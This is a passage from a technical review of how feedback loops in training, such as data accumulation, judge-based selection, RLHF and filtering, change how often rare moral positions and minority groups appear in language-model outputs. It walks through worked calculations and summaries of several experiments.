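These examples assume that a single token determines which position the model takes. If a model reaches the same 1% position through two separate choices, each with a probability of 10%, the 0.95 threshold removes neither and c is 1. But a temperature of 0.7 still reduces the position's share to about 0.17%. The effect of a setting on a moral position therefore depends on the choices that lead to it, and the same setting can change the shares of two equally rare positions by very different amounts.

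Sharpened sampling can even favour a rare position, which puts c above 1. Suppose that texts defending the position make up 1% of the total and always begin with the same word, while the other 99% begin with 990 different words, each with a probability of 0.1%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 then raises the position's share from 1% to 2.6%, because its opening word is more probable than any other. A position usually stated in fixed wording, such as a religious commandment, might gain in this way. If c stayed at 1.5, accumulation would raise a 1% share to about 2.5% at generation 10. Using a judge to select texts can also raise or lower c.

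When c rises with the share, small differences in the share can keep growing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured this effect in a different loop, in which an AI agent answers questions from a store of its own notes and adds each answer to the store. The agent was more likely to repeat a false claim when more of the notes it retrieved contained that claim. In the main test, 90% of the notes were false at the start. Only 3.6% of 220 runs ended in a middle range, compared with the 20.6% expected if outcomes were evenly spread. Most of the others ended with either very few false notes or almost only false notes. When the team replaced the agent with a simulated reader that ignored the mix of notes, 113 of 300 runs (38%) ended in the middle range.

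The team does not claim that this carries over to training successive models, which average over a whole dataset instead of reading a few notes at a time. But it illustrates a danger in reporting only averages over many runs, since the average outcome in their experiment described just 8.2% of the runs.

### Feedback in classifiers and text models

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied accumulation before the main papers on model collapse appeared, and they tracked shares directly. In each round, people add m new examples to the pool and the latest model adds k. Their example uses photographs of health workers that give no clue whether each person is a doctor or a nurse, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A classifier that always picks the likelier label will label every new person a nurse, while one that samples labels according to their probabilities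 will label a third of them doctors and preserve the original balance.

They call a training method consistently calibrated if, on average, a tracked property is as common in the model's outputs as in its training data, to within an error δ. For such a method, they prove that the property's expected share among the outputs never departs from its original share by more than

δ(m + k)/m.

If models add 80% of the new examples, the limit is 5δ. With faithful sampling, δ is zero, so the expected share does not change, as in the urn model. The theorem also shows that a small error need not grow without bound as long as people keep contributing examples.

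The bound is weak for a rare position, though, because δ is an absolute difference. If a model halves the frequency of a 1% position, δ is at least 0.5 percentage points. A limit of 5δ is then at least 2.5 points, which is more than the position's whole share, so the bound allows the position to disappear. Without new human examples, the simple bound becomes infinite. A longer form still applies, but it grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds. With equal batches, it allows an error of about 3δ after ten rounds and 5.2δ after 100.

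In one of their experiments, a minority share fell even though people kept adding data. They trained an image model to label activities and the people in them, starting with 20,000 original examples and adding 5,000 in each round. In the activities they tracked, such as cooking, about 70% of the people were labelled "female", but the first model used that label 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rate had risen to 97% when models labelled 80% of the new images, and to 95% when models labelled half of them.

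The minority's share fell from 30% to 10% in the first model's output, so c was 1/3. If c had stayed at that value, the calculation for accumulating data would predict final shares of about 5% and 7%. The observed shares were 3% and 5%, which suggests that c fell as the minority shrank, as it does at low temperature. In activities where most of the people were male, the male share grew instead, so the majority grew in both cases.

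Results for text were more mixed. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences, some of them toxic, and had models write 80% of the new completions over 13 rounds. A classifier marked 23% of the original completions as toxic but only 14.5% of those from the first model. By the end, the share was still 14.5% with nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.9 but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. A constant c of 14.5/23, or 0.63, would have led to about 10%, so the simple calculation predicts too steep a decline in this case. The team attributes the difference to later models having more data and matching its toxicity better, which offset some of the loss. A developer therefore cannot assume that the first model's c will hold for later ones. Toxic sentences are also far more common than the rare moral positions considered here.

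### Why short experiments would miss the decline

Suppose c is 0.5 because of how the developer samples from each model. The first model's users would already see the position half as often as they should, but its test loss would be perfect because test loss uses the model's own probabilities, before temperature or truncation changes them. The loss starts to rise only when a later model trains on the altered texts, and then it rises very slowly.

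For the 500-token documents about the dying patient, with a best possible perplexity of 20.0855, the calculation gives:

| Generation | Share of the family answer in the training data | Excess loss per document, in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 20.0855 |
| 10 | 0.35% | 0.0040 | 20.0857 |
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.013 | 20.0861 |
| 1,000 | 0.036% | 0.024 | 20.0865 |

The excess loss grows without limit, eventually as the logarithm of the generation number, but it rises by only about 0.01 nats per document between the hundredth generation and the thousandth. The language-model experiments on accumulation ran for about ten generations at most. By then, the share would have fallen by almost two-thirds, while perplexity would have changed only in the fourth decimal place. A flat loss curve over ten generations is therefore not evidence that the share stayed the same.

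Average performance can improve while a share drifts. In another experiment by Taori and Hashimoto, half the pictures in a dataset showed dogs. Over 90 rounds in which models labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8%. Its overall accuracy rose by 1.6% because it had ten times as much data.

They also found a case in which a share became more stable while average loss got much worse. In text from their beam-search models, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 2.5 at the start to 5.7 after 13 rounds. They then trained GPT-2 for five times as many epochs, so that it overfitted its data and matched the data's frequencies more closely. Its initial perplexity on test text rose from 32 to 599, but after 13 rounds its completions averaged only 0.8 quotation marks.

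## Selection in post-training, and whether human data are kept

The accumulation results depend on keeping the original data in the pool and adding the model's outputs without selecting among them. Post-training often meets neither condition. In this stage, a developer turns a model trained on a large body of text into an assistant by making some answers more likely than others. Of the accumulation experiments, the Gemma 2 fine-tuning runs came closest to this stage, but the team kept the original examples and did not filter the responses it added.

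### Where human-written text goes

In rejection sampling, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best one. The judge may be a person, an automatic test or a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences). The model writes all the responses, though people may have written the prompts. The model's responses replace human-written ones in the training data unless the developer mixes some back in, and even then the human-written ones make up a smaller share.

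In self-distillation, a model learns from its own responses or those of an earlier version, with or without a judge. Human-written responses are again absent or diluted. If there is no judge and the sampling is faithful, each position keeps its share on average.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The main model then writes responses, and training raises the probability of those with a high reward. This step needs no human-written responses. Human judgement enters through the reward model, and human text influences the result only through what the starting model learned from it. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model usually limits how far the new model can move. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains directly on pairs of preferred and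 rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

Users can also select outputs before a developer collects them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users ask for a larger version of the one they like, and only these enlarged pictures enter JourneyDB, a public dataset. A developer who trains on JourneyDB therefore trains on selected outputs without running a judge.

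### How a judge changes a share

Suppose a model gives the family answer in 1% of its replies about the dying patient. For each training example, the developer draws two replies and keeps the one that a judge prefers. If w is the chance that the judge prefers the rare answer when the other reply gives a common one, a share of q becomes

q² + 2wq(1 − q).

The first term covers pairs in which both replies give the rare answer. If the judge prefers the common answer 70% of the time, w is 0.3 and the family answer falls from 1% to 0.60% in one round. A judge with the opposite preference raises it to 1.40%. If the judge has no preference, w is 0.5 and the share stays at 1% on average. These figures and the later ones that continue the example are original calculations.

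Drawing more candidates can strengthen the effect, but how much depends on why the judge sometimes prefers the family answer. In a common model of noisy preferences, the judge picks each candidate with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The family answer's share then falls to 0.45% with 16 candidates, and even an unlimited number would leave it at about 0.43% after one round. If the judge instead always picks the highest-scoring candidate, and the scores for each answer follow a bell curve of the same width, the share falls to 0.22% with 16 candidates and 0.14% with 64. Two judges with the same preference rates in pairwise comparisons can therefore reduce a rare position's share by different amounts when choosing among many candidates.

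Ferbach and colleagues analyse what happens when this kind of selection repeats. In their first setting, each model trains only on selected outputs of the previous one. They assume the noisy preference model and a generator that can fit any distribution perfectly. Under these assumptions, every round raises the average of the exponentiated reward by an amount that depends on how much the reward still varies between outputs. This variation eventually vanishes, and the model converges to producing only the first model's highest-reward outputs, in their original proportions to one another.

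In this limit, the family answer survives only if some versions of it earn the top reward. If the judge scores only clarity, the family answer and "no" both remain when their clearest defences tie, but the family answer disappears when its clearest defence scores even slightly lower.

The team also found that, when the number of candidates is very large, t rounds of selection and retraining give exactly the same result as one RLHF run whose KL penalty has a weight of 1/t. Each such round with the 70% judge multiplies the odds of the family answer by 3/7. Ten rounds would reduce its probability from 1% to 0.0002%, and so would a single RLHF run with the same rewards and a weak penalty, with a weight of 0.1.

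To illustrate the theory, the team trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 pictures, and the team kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model's output collapsed towards aeroplanes over ten rounds. When the reward was only the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

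The confidence experiment is the more worrying one for moral positions. A judge asked to score only clarity or helpfulness will still favour common positions if it rates familiar arguments as clearer, and this could change the mix of positions when the developer expected it to stay the same. The experiment does not show that this happens with moral arguments, and each of its classes made up a tenth of the original pictures, far more than 1%.

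### Original data in a fixed proportion

In Ferbach and colleagues' second setting, a fixed proportion h of each round's training set comes from the original distribution, and the rest consists of selected outputs from the latest model. Every position therefore keeps at least h times its original share, even if the judge never selects it. If half of each training set is original, the family answer cannot fall below 0.5%.

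This floor follows from the mixture, and it gives rare positions a stronger guarantee than the theorem the team proves. The theorem bounds the KL divergence measured from the model to the original data, the reverse of the direction that corresponds to test loss. In this reverse direction, a model that drops a 1% position and leaves everything else in proportion has a divergence of only 0.01 nats. With two candidates and selected outputs making up one third of each training set, the theorem allows up to 0.69 nats, so it doesn't rule out this loss. The theorem also applies only when original data make up more than half of each training set for two candidates, or more than three quarters for four.

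The share can still move from its starting value even when it has a floor. The team proves that the average exponentiated reward stays above its starting value whenever the original data contain outputs with different rewards, so the judge's preference continues to affect the result. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the confidence reward, where two thirds of each training set was original data, the classes stayed roughly equal while the reward rose and then levelled off.

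Accumulation keeps the original data too, but their proportion shrinks as selected outputs join the pool. The next table continues the example with two candidates. The family answer starts at 1% of the training data, and the table gives its share after 10 and 100 rounds of selection, ignoring random sampling error.

| What each model trains on | Judge prefers common answers: 10 rounds | 100 rounds | Judge prefers the family answer: 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
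|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest selected outputs only | 0.006% | practically none | 24% | nearly 100% |
| Original data plus all selected outputs | 0.43% | 0.18% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Half original data, half latest selected outputs | 0.72% | 0.72% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Accumulation slows the change in both directions, but only a fixed proportion of human data stops it. Protection therefore depends on how much of each training run is human data, not just on whether the developer has kept that data. A human dataset kept in full within a pool a hundred times its size protects a rare position much less than one that makes up half of every training run.

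Even a fixed proportion of real data may be too small if someone manipulates the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes CIFAR-10 experiments in which an attacker distorts the choices used to select pictures for the next round of training. Mixing in real pictures brought the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount did not defend against the attack.

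### Filtering while the pool accumulates

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct theoretical result on filtering under accumulation. Kazdan and colleagues had shown that accumulation preserves most of the variance in a bell-curve model. The paper extends this model to many dimensions and adds a filter. In each generation, the filter keeps a fixed fraction of the new samples, choosing those closest to a target. Only these are added to the pool, which always retains the original data.

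With this filter, accumulation no longer prevents collapse. The mean of the fitted curve converges to the target, and its variance shrinks to zero. A second theorem bounds the variance after t generations by a constant times t to the power −ψ, where ψ is positive and grows as the filter becomes stricter. This bound is a power law, like the decay of a share that models under-produce, and both result from the dilution of the original data.

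Even a mild filter removes most of the variance over many generations. If the curve has one dimension, the target is at its centre, and the filter removes only the most extreme 10% of samples, ψ is about 0.38 and roughly a fifth of the original variance remains at the hundredth generation. Larger samples would not help. In the team's ten-dimensional simulations, which kept the best 5% of samples, the variance followed nearly the same path whether each generation added 100, 300 or 500 samples.

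The theorems assume data that follow a bell curve, a score that peaks at a single target, and a starting point close enough to that target. A filter that only removes garbled text has no such target. Variance doesn't measure how common a position is, because a single bell curve contains no separate groups that could survive or vanish.

The team's simulations with other distributions are more relevant to the question about shares. One used a mixture of several groups of unequal size. After 200 generations, the smallest group made up 21% to 28% of the distribution, depending on the sample size, when data accumulated without a filter. When data accumulated with the filter, it made up 16% or 17%. When filtered data replaced the old data, the group vanished at two of the three sample sizes and fell to about 1% at the third.

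Under filtered accumulation, the small group shrank but was in no danger of disappearing. Its share fell much less than the overall spread of the distribution, which dropped to between 7% and 14% of its starting value. But a group with a fifth of the data is much safer than a position found in one text in a hundred, and a different target in this simulation might have left the group with a larger or smaller share.

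The image experiments are less informative about accumulation than the paper's framing suggests, because the team left the original pictures out of the training pool. The experiments used CIFAR-10, the CelebA faces and a third collection of pictures. In each round the model generated 200,000 pictures, a filter kept 50,000 for the pool, and the next model trained on a random 50,000 from the pool. The team used the original pictures only as references for the filters, so the experiments test filtering on a growing collection of purely synthetic data.

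The team divided the original pictures unevenly among ten parties, so that a filter had access to only a skewed part of them. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a measure of how much of the real variety the model still covered was 0.48 when the pictures were chosen at random. Three published filters all did worse, scoring between 0.35 and 0.47. On faces, the same filters did better than random choice, scoring between 0.46 and 0.51 compared with 0.28. The team suggests that faces resemble one another so closely that even a skewed reference set preserves their basic features. Selection can evidently protect or reduce variety, depending on the data and the filter.

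In one small text experiment, researchers repeatedly fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on an English news-summary dataset. A filter kept the outputs that shared the most wording with reference texts about technology. Performance on other topics dropped early and stayed below that of a model trained on randomly chosen outputs. The researchers present this as a narrow check, not a general test of language models. The experiment tracked whole topics, so it cannot show what happened to different opinions within a topic.

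To fix this, the team combined information from all ten parties, without sharing their raw pictures, and filtered against this broader reference. Coverage on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.57 or 0.58. One of the two methods also rewards variety directly, by giving less credit for each additional sample of a kind already chosen. Such a filter could protect the family answer in moral texts, but only if some party's reference texts contained it. A judge with no example of the family answer might score it as a failure to answer the question.

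### What one pass of post-training removes

A position can become rare in a model's answers even without feedback between generations. Dierking and colleagues studied a single pass of post-training, in which none of the trained model's outputs were used as training data. They used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. Their main dataset was CDEval, which contains 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, with two possible actions each. Every question belongs to one of six value disputes, such as whether to put individual goals or the group first. For each dispute, the team trained one copy of a model towards each side and tested both copies on questions they had not seen.

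The study concerns cultural values and survey opinions, with two reasonable sides to each question. It did not use a dataset of moral judgements because most of these treat one answer as correct, to check whether a model agrees with the human consensus, and others do not pair each question with answers from clearly labelled perspectives.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 on answers from one side had these effects, averaged over all twelve training runs. The last column gives results for the same models after they were also trained to recognise which answer matches a described perspective. A language model rated the free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

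| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises the matching answer for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Chooses either side's answer when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Default free-text answer (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-text answer when told to take the opposing side (7 = opposing side) | 6.28 | 5.12 | 6.63 |

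When prompts did not ask for the opposing side, it disappeared from the multiple-choice answers. When prompts did ask for it, it was still almost absent from multiple choice, but free-text answers lost much less of it. The knowledge evidently remained, because a small amount of recognition training restored the multiple-choice answers on request and left the default answers mostly unchanged. Part of this recovery may reflect practice with a similar task, since the recognition prompts closely resembled the test prompts.

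The DPO results showed more clearly that a position can vanish from a model's default answers while remaining available. On GPT-4.1 mini, the trained side dominated the default answers at every setting. The model could still follow both sides on more than 80% of questions under the weakest pressure, but on fewer than 25% under the strongest.

The RLHF experiments show what can happen when a reward model is the only record of human disagreement. To imitate a divided group of raters, the team reversed the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions. The reward models still scored the majority side higher on nearly all questions in most of the disputes. Under the strongest pressure, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side by default on 93% of questions with this split, compared with 92% when the raters were unanimous and 70% when they were split 55 to 45.

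A minority of 25% among the raters thus had almost no effect on the finished model, and a minority of 1% would presumably have even less. However, the set-up made the minority easier to lose, because each question had only one label and the reward model was never trained on a divided vote over the same question. The percentages are also less certain than those for ordinary fine-tuning, because the RLHF models on average put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters that the test compares.

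Results on survey opinions were similar in direction but smaller. On each question, the majorities of two American groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, held opposing views. After training towards one group, the model gave that group's answer to 93% of the political questions by default, and its ability to follow both groups on request fell from 46% to 31%. Before this training, that ability was already poor, and the model already favoured the liberal group by default, giving that group's answer 82% of the time.

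The team deliberately made the training one-sided and does not claim that it resembles the post-training of commercial models, which combines many goals. Both sides of each dispute are also common views, and the test prompts described the opposing side.

The team proposes adding a second penalty to RLHF, which applies when the mix of perspectives in the model's answers departs from a target mix that the developer sets. As the pressure for reward grows, ordinary RLHF drives the probability of a less rewarded perspective towards zero, but with the second penalty every perspective in the target keeps some probability.

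The guarantee is weak for a rare position. If the target for the family answer is 1% and its best version earns less reward than the best common answer, its share settles below 1%. When the reward gap equals the penalty weight, the share is 0.37%. The developer also has to know of the position to include it in the target. So far the team has tried the method in two settings on one model.

### Starting again from a pretrained model

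The loss that Dierking and colleagues found would compound only if the outputs of one release shaped the training of the next. This can happen in post-training, when a new model is trained on its predecessor's responses, or in pretraining, when published outputs enter the new corpus. If a developer instead ran the same post-training on the same pretrained model every year, with the same human preference data, each release would under-produce the opposing side to the same degree.

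Many developers return to a pretrained model instead of fine-tuning the same model indefinitely. This reintroduces human text, because the pretrained model learned from it. How much that helps depends on how strongly the new post-training overrides what the pretrained model learned. Suppose the finished model's share of the family answer is a weighted average. The pretrained model, which still gives the answer 1% of the time, has weight a. The remaining weight goes to selected responses from the previous release, and the judge that selects them multiplies the answer's share by about 0.6 in each round. The formula for a steady supply of human text then applies, with a as the human proportion. Instead of falling towards zero, the share settles at 71% of its original value if a = 0.5, and at 22% if a = 0.1.

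The value of a for moral positions is unknown, but Dierking and colleagues' experiments suggest that it can be very small for default answers. They fine-tuned models on one side's answers, using only about 220 to 250 questions in each run. The models chose that side on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The pretrained model's knowledge of the other side appeared mainly in free text and in the quick recovery after recognition training. A restart may therefore do more to keep a rare position available on request than to keep it in default answers.

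The protection also weakens if the pretrained model changes. A developer who reuses an old pretrained model or corpus starts from the same share of the family answer each time. A developer who trains on a new crawl of the web starts from a mix of human text and published model outputs, and those outputs have already passed through the judges of earlier releases. If people still write a fifth of the new texts on the question, the same formula puts the family answer's share of the corpus at about 38% of its original level before any new post-training begins.

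## Experiments on minority groups, opinions and moral content

A direct test of whether accumulation protects rare moral positions would start with human texts on moral questions, add each model's outputs to them, and count how often a rare position appears in the outputs of later models. None of the closest experiments does all of this. They differ in how the researchers handled the original data and what they counted.

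| Material | What happened to the original data | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets by US senators | Fresh human tweets and model outputs joined a growing pool, and each model trained on a sample of it | Tweets in eight bands from far left to far right |
| Short biographies | Model-written versions replaced them, with human text kept only as openings or examples | How well a model recognised the professions of men and women |
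| Pictures of T-shirts and bags | Fresh real pictures filled a fixed part of each training set, and older data dropped out | Bags, and typical bags |
| Circumstances that change a moral judgement | Filtered outputs replaced the earlier data for two rounds and joined them in a third | Different valid circumstances in ten samples |
| General English text | Model outputs replaced all earlier text | 17 features of grammar and style |

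### Partisan tweets in a growing pool

The experiment on tweets is the only one in which human text accumulated. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a first model on 8,000 human texts. After each generation they added 4,000 texts to a pool, some written by the latest model and the rest newly drawn from the human dataset. They then trained the next model on 4,000 texts sampled from the pool. Each generation started from a pretrained model chosen at random from four, each with one to two billion parameters. They ran the loop for 20 generations and repeated it with five random seeds.

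This setup is accumulate-subsample with fresh human text added steadily. Kovač and colleagues do not specify whether the first 8,000 texts stayed in the pool, but human tweets kept entering it either way, because the fresh texts came from the same source.

For the political test, they used tweets that US senators posted in 2021. A larger language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). The team divided the tweets into a left-wing half and a right-wing half, then mixed them into five starting datasets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tweets came from the left-wing half.

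Over the generations, the shares of extreme-left and extreme-right tweets tended to fall and the share of neutral tweets rose. The shares of moderate tweets on both sides stayed roughly the same. Non-political tweets became only slightly more common, so the models' output stayed on the subject of politics but became less partisan. The team suggests that neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones.

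The average lean of the models' tweets was harder to interpret. It moved towards the centre when the human tweets were strongly left-wing or right-wing. When the human tweets were moderately left-wing, it moved further left, and when they were moderately right-wing, it ended up on the left. A pull towards a single point somewhat left of centre would produce all three patterns.

This is the best available evidence that some opinions can become less common even while human text accumulates, but it applies only partly to rare moral positions. Extreme tweets are not necessarily rare, especially in a dataset drawn entirely from one party's side, and a rare moral position may not be extreme. For example, the family answer has no obvious place on a left-right scale, and a general drift towards compromise might even help it.

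Kovač and colleagues also evaluated only 250 generated texts at a time, too few to track a position that appears in one text in a hundred. The political-lean scores depend on what one language model rates as neutral. The team checked that model's ratings of text quality against human ratings but describes no such check for political lean.

Their sampling settings may explain some of the loss. They used a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more likely, and a min-p cut-off of 0.2, which discards any token less than a fifth as probable as the most probable one. If a single token decides the answer in the dying patient example, the cut-off removes the family answer, whether it is applied before or after the temperature. The models may therefore have under-produced some opinions from the first generation on.

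### Whether models learn more readily from synthetic text

The shift towards neutral tweets may also come from the pretrained models. Each generation started from a fresh pretrained model, so any preference for neutral wording that these models shared would affect the output every time. Kovač and colleagues propose a similar explanation for an odd result on Wikipedia paragraphs, where variety fell most when the added texts were a mixture of human and synthetic ones, and less when nearly all were synthetic.

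They hypothesize that synthetic text has a stronger effect on training than human text because it fits a pretrained model's existing predictions. With few synthetic texts, the human ones still dominate. With an even mixture, the model learns little from the human half, so it is effectively training on a smaller dataset. When almost all the text is synthetic, little of the dataset is lost in this way, and the model learns from a larger synthetic set.

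If this is right, keeping a rare human text in the pool through accumulation would not guarantee that the model learned much from it. But the team did not measure how strongly each kind of text influenced the models. The support comes from a toy simulation in which each model is a table of how often each whole number has appeared, with a built-in preference for even numbers. The dip at middling mixtures appeared only when the human data contained no even numbers, both with and without accumulation. The published description of the simulation seems incomplete, because it multiplies each count by the model's preference, and a count of zero would stay at zero however strong the preference was.

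The amount of fresh human text had a clearer effect. On a large collection of ordinary tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when one in 16 of the added texts was synthetic. They fell more at one in eight and one in four, and the decline levelled off when about half were synthetic. The first result is unsurprising given the earlier formula for a steady supply of human text. If 15 of every 16 added texts were human, a position would keep about 94% of its original share of the pool even if the models never wrote it.

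Much of this comparison used relative scores, which divide the quality or variety of the last generation's output by that of the first model's. These scores isolate the effect of repeated training but exclude anything the first model had already lost. If the first model never gave the family answer, its absence 19 generations later would not count as a decline.

The same team ran 1,600 training loops on 800 collections of texts to test which kinds of human data degrade most. Quality and variety fell more when the texts had a varied vocabulary, but quality fell less when they covered a wide range of meanings. A debate in which people defend many positions in similar words might therefore degrade less than one with colourful language and few ideas, although the team did not sort the collections by the opinions in them.

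In a further test, the models trained on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter texts together. Of the 21 statistically significant links between a property of the human data and a later change, only three were between different sites, about as many as chance would produce among the 72 cross-site links tested. If moral positions behave like the general properties the team measured, a position that is well defended on Wikipedia might still fade from a model's tweets.

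### Nurses, rappers and professors

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied a minority within a category, such as men among nurses. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which replaced the old training set in each of five rounds.

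Some human text remained in the prompts. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, and those tokens stayed in the new training text, so nearly half of an average biography was still human. In the other version, the prompt contained three human biographies as examples, but only the model's own text entered the training set. The team also tried both continuing to train the same model and restarting from an earlier one each time.

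To measure bias, they showed the model human-written biographies that it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The accuracy gap between men's and women's biographies, combined over all professions, changed as follows, in percentage points.

| Training | First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
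| Human openings, same model continues | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Human openings, restart each round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Human examples, same model continues | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Human examples, restart each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

The gap widened in all four synthetic versions but not in the human-only one, so repeated training alone does not explain the widening. But much of the increase came in the first round, and the gap rose steadily after that in only some versions. In the third row, the gap nearly returned to its starting point. By then the model scored 24.6% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. The gap may have narrowed again because the model had become worse at everything.

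Men make up about 9% of the nurses in the test data. When the same model continued from human openings, its accuracy on male nurses went from 9 to 43 points below its accuracy on female nurses. Women make up about 10% of the rappers, yet in the same run their disadvantage shrank from 15 points to 5. Neither sex is rare among attorneys, but the accuracy gap between them grew from 21 points to 49. Being a small minority was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a group's accuracy to fall relative to the other sex's.

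Results for individual professions also fluctuated a great deal. With a restart in each round, the disadvantage of male nurses went from 27 points to 15, 8, 49 and finally 12. The results do not include repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of this variation is due to chance.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear, and they note that perplexity improved in the meantime. But they measured perplexity on the data used for training in each round. Synthetic biographies are more predictable than human ones, so a model can score better on them even if its predictions of human text stay the same or get worse. The falling perplexity therefore doesn't show that test loss stayed flat.

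The results from the restarted models support the claim better. After five rounds with human openings, their MMLU score had fallen only from 42.1% to 39.1%, while the accuracy gap had grown by almost five points. The human-only models, which kept training without a restart, lost more general knowledge, but their gap did not grow.

These results all come from replacement, so they cannot show what accumulation would have done. The test also measured recognition, and the team did not count how many male nurses the models wrote about. A similar moral test would check whether a model can still identify an argument for the family answer when someone else has written it, not whether it offers that answer unprompted. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) also found that such loops disproportionately harm the representation of minority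 groups.

### A category and its typical members

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with pictures of bags shows how a position could keep its share while losing its characteristic arguments. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and accessories, and mixed 80% T-shirts with 20% bags. In the main test, each training set of 128 pictures combined 72 new real ones with 56 from the latest model, and left out all older pictures, both real and synthetic.

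A classifier identified which generated pictures were bags. The researchers called a bag typical if the classifier's confidence in it was at least the median for real bags, so roughly half of the real bags qualified. Before the synthetic pictures went back into training, the researchers added noise to the compressed codes from which the model generated them.

The noise turned some T-shirts into shapes that the classifier took for bags, which raised the share of bags among the returned pictures from 21.8% to 24.0% in an average round. It also distorted the typical bags, whose share fell from 6.5% to 2.8%. In each round, about 70% of the typical bags no longer counted as typical. As a result, typical bags fell to 57% of their real share over six rounds, while the share of bags as a whole held up.

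Without the added noise, typical bags kept 82% of their share, so the noise caused most of the loss. Typical bags fell below half of their real share in 35% of the runs with noise and 9% of those without it. When 112 of the 128 pictures were real, this happened in only 8% of the runs with noise.

Rarer classes did worse. The researchers also tried 16 combinations with no added noise, in which bags made up 1.25% to 12.5% of the real pictures and each training set included 16 to 76 real pictures. In 15 of the 16, more than a fifth of the runs ended with typical bags below half their real share. The tiny training sets explain much of this, because a set of 128 pictures with 1.25% bags contains only one or two bags on average. Even a web corpus can contain just as few texts that defend a rare moral position.

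A moral position could change in the same way. Later models might often write that "it is up to each family" to politely avoid the question about the dying patient. A classifier that looks for the conclusion would count these replies as family answers, even if the original argument for that answer had become rare.

One weakness of the comparison is that the classifier's confidence measures how easily it recognises a bag. The most recognisable defence of a moral position may be a slogan, while the best argument for it may be an unusual text that the classifier would label with low confidence. A study of moral positions would need to define in advance which reasons matter and count them separately. It would also need to test whether anything in a text loop, such as repeated paraphrasing, has the same effect as the noise added to the pictures.

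### Moral circumstances and a filter for repetition

Variety increased in the experiment closest to moral content. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained models to describe circumstances that make an everyday action more or less acceptable, and to explain why. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge.

GPT-3 produced the starting data by writing circumstances and reasons for 60,000 actions. A second model, the critic, removed the poor ones, and a smaller student model with 3 billion parameters trained on the rest. The student then wrote ten circumstances in each direction for new actions. The critic filtered these, and another filter removed any circumstance that meant the same as one already kept. The student trained on what was left, and the cycle repeated. For the final model, the team combined the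 newest outputs with the earlier training sets.

People then judged how many of ten sampled circumstances were valid, and an automatic test counted how many of the valid ones differed in meaning. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Valid, out of ten | Valid and different | Different, as a share of valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 5.36 | 4.78 | 89% |
| After one round | 6.04 | 5.05 | 84% |
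| After two rounds | 6.26 | 5.21 | 83% |
| Final student | 7.26 | 5.69 | 78% |
| After one round, one candidate kept | 5.74 | 2.54 | 44% |
| After two rounds, one candidate kept | 6.13 | 2.16 | 35% |

In the main version, the number of different valid circumstances rose from 4.78 to 5.69. When the team kept only the top candidate for each prompt, the number fell to 2.54 and then to 2.16, although a larger share of the circumstances was valid than at the start. Removing only the repetition filter had a smaller effect, and the number was 4.73 after two rounds. Training on many candidates therefore seems to have mattered more than removing duplicates. The single-candidate models also trained on far fewer examples, about 55,000 compared with more than 430,000, but the first student trained on only 85,000 and still produced 4.78 different valid circumstances.

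The final student wrote almost two more valid circumstances in every ten than the first student did, but fewer than one more distinct circumstance. Some of this gap is expected, because a longer list of valid circumstances has more chances for repetition. Still, the result is clearer evidence of fewer bad answers than of a wider range of moral thought.

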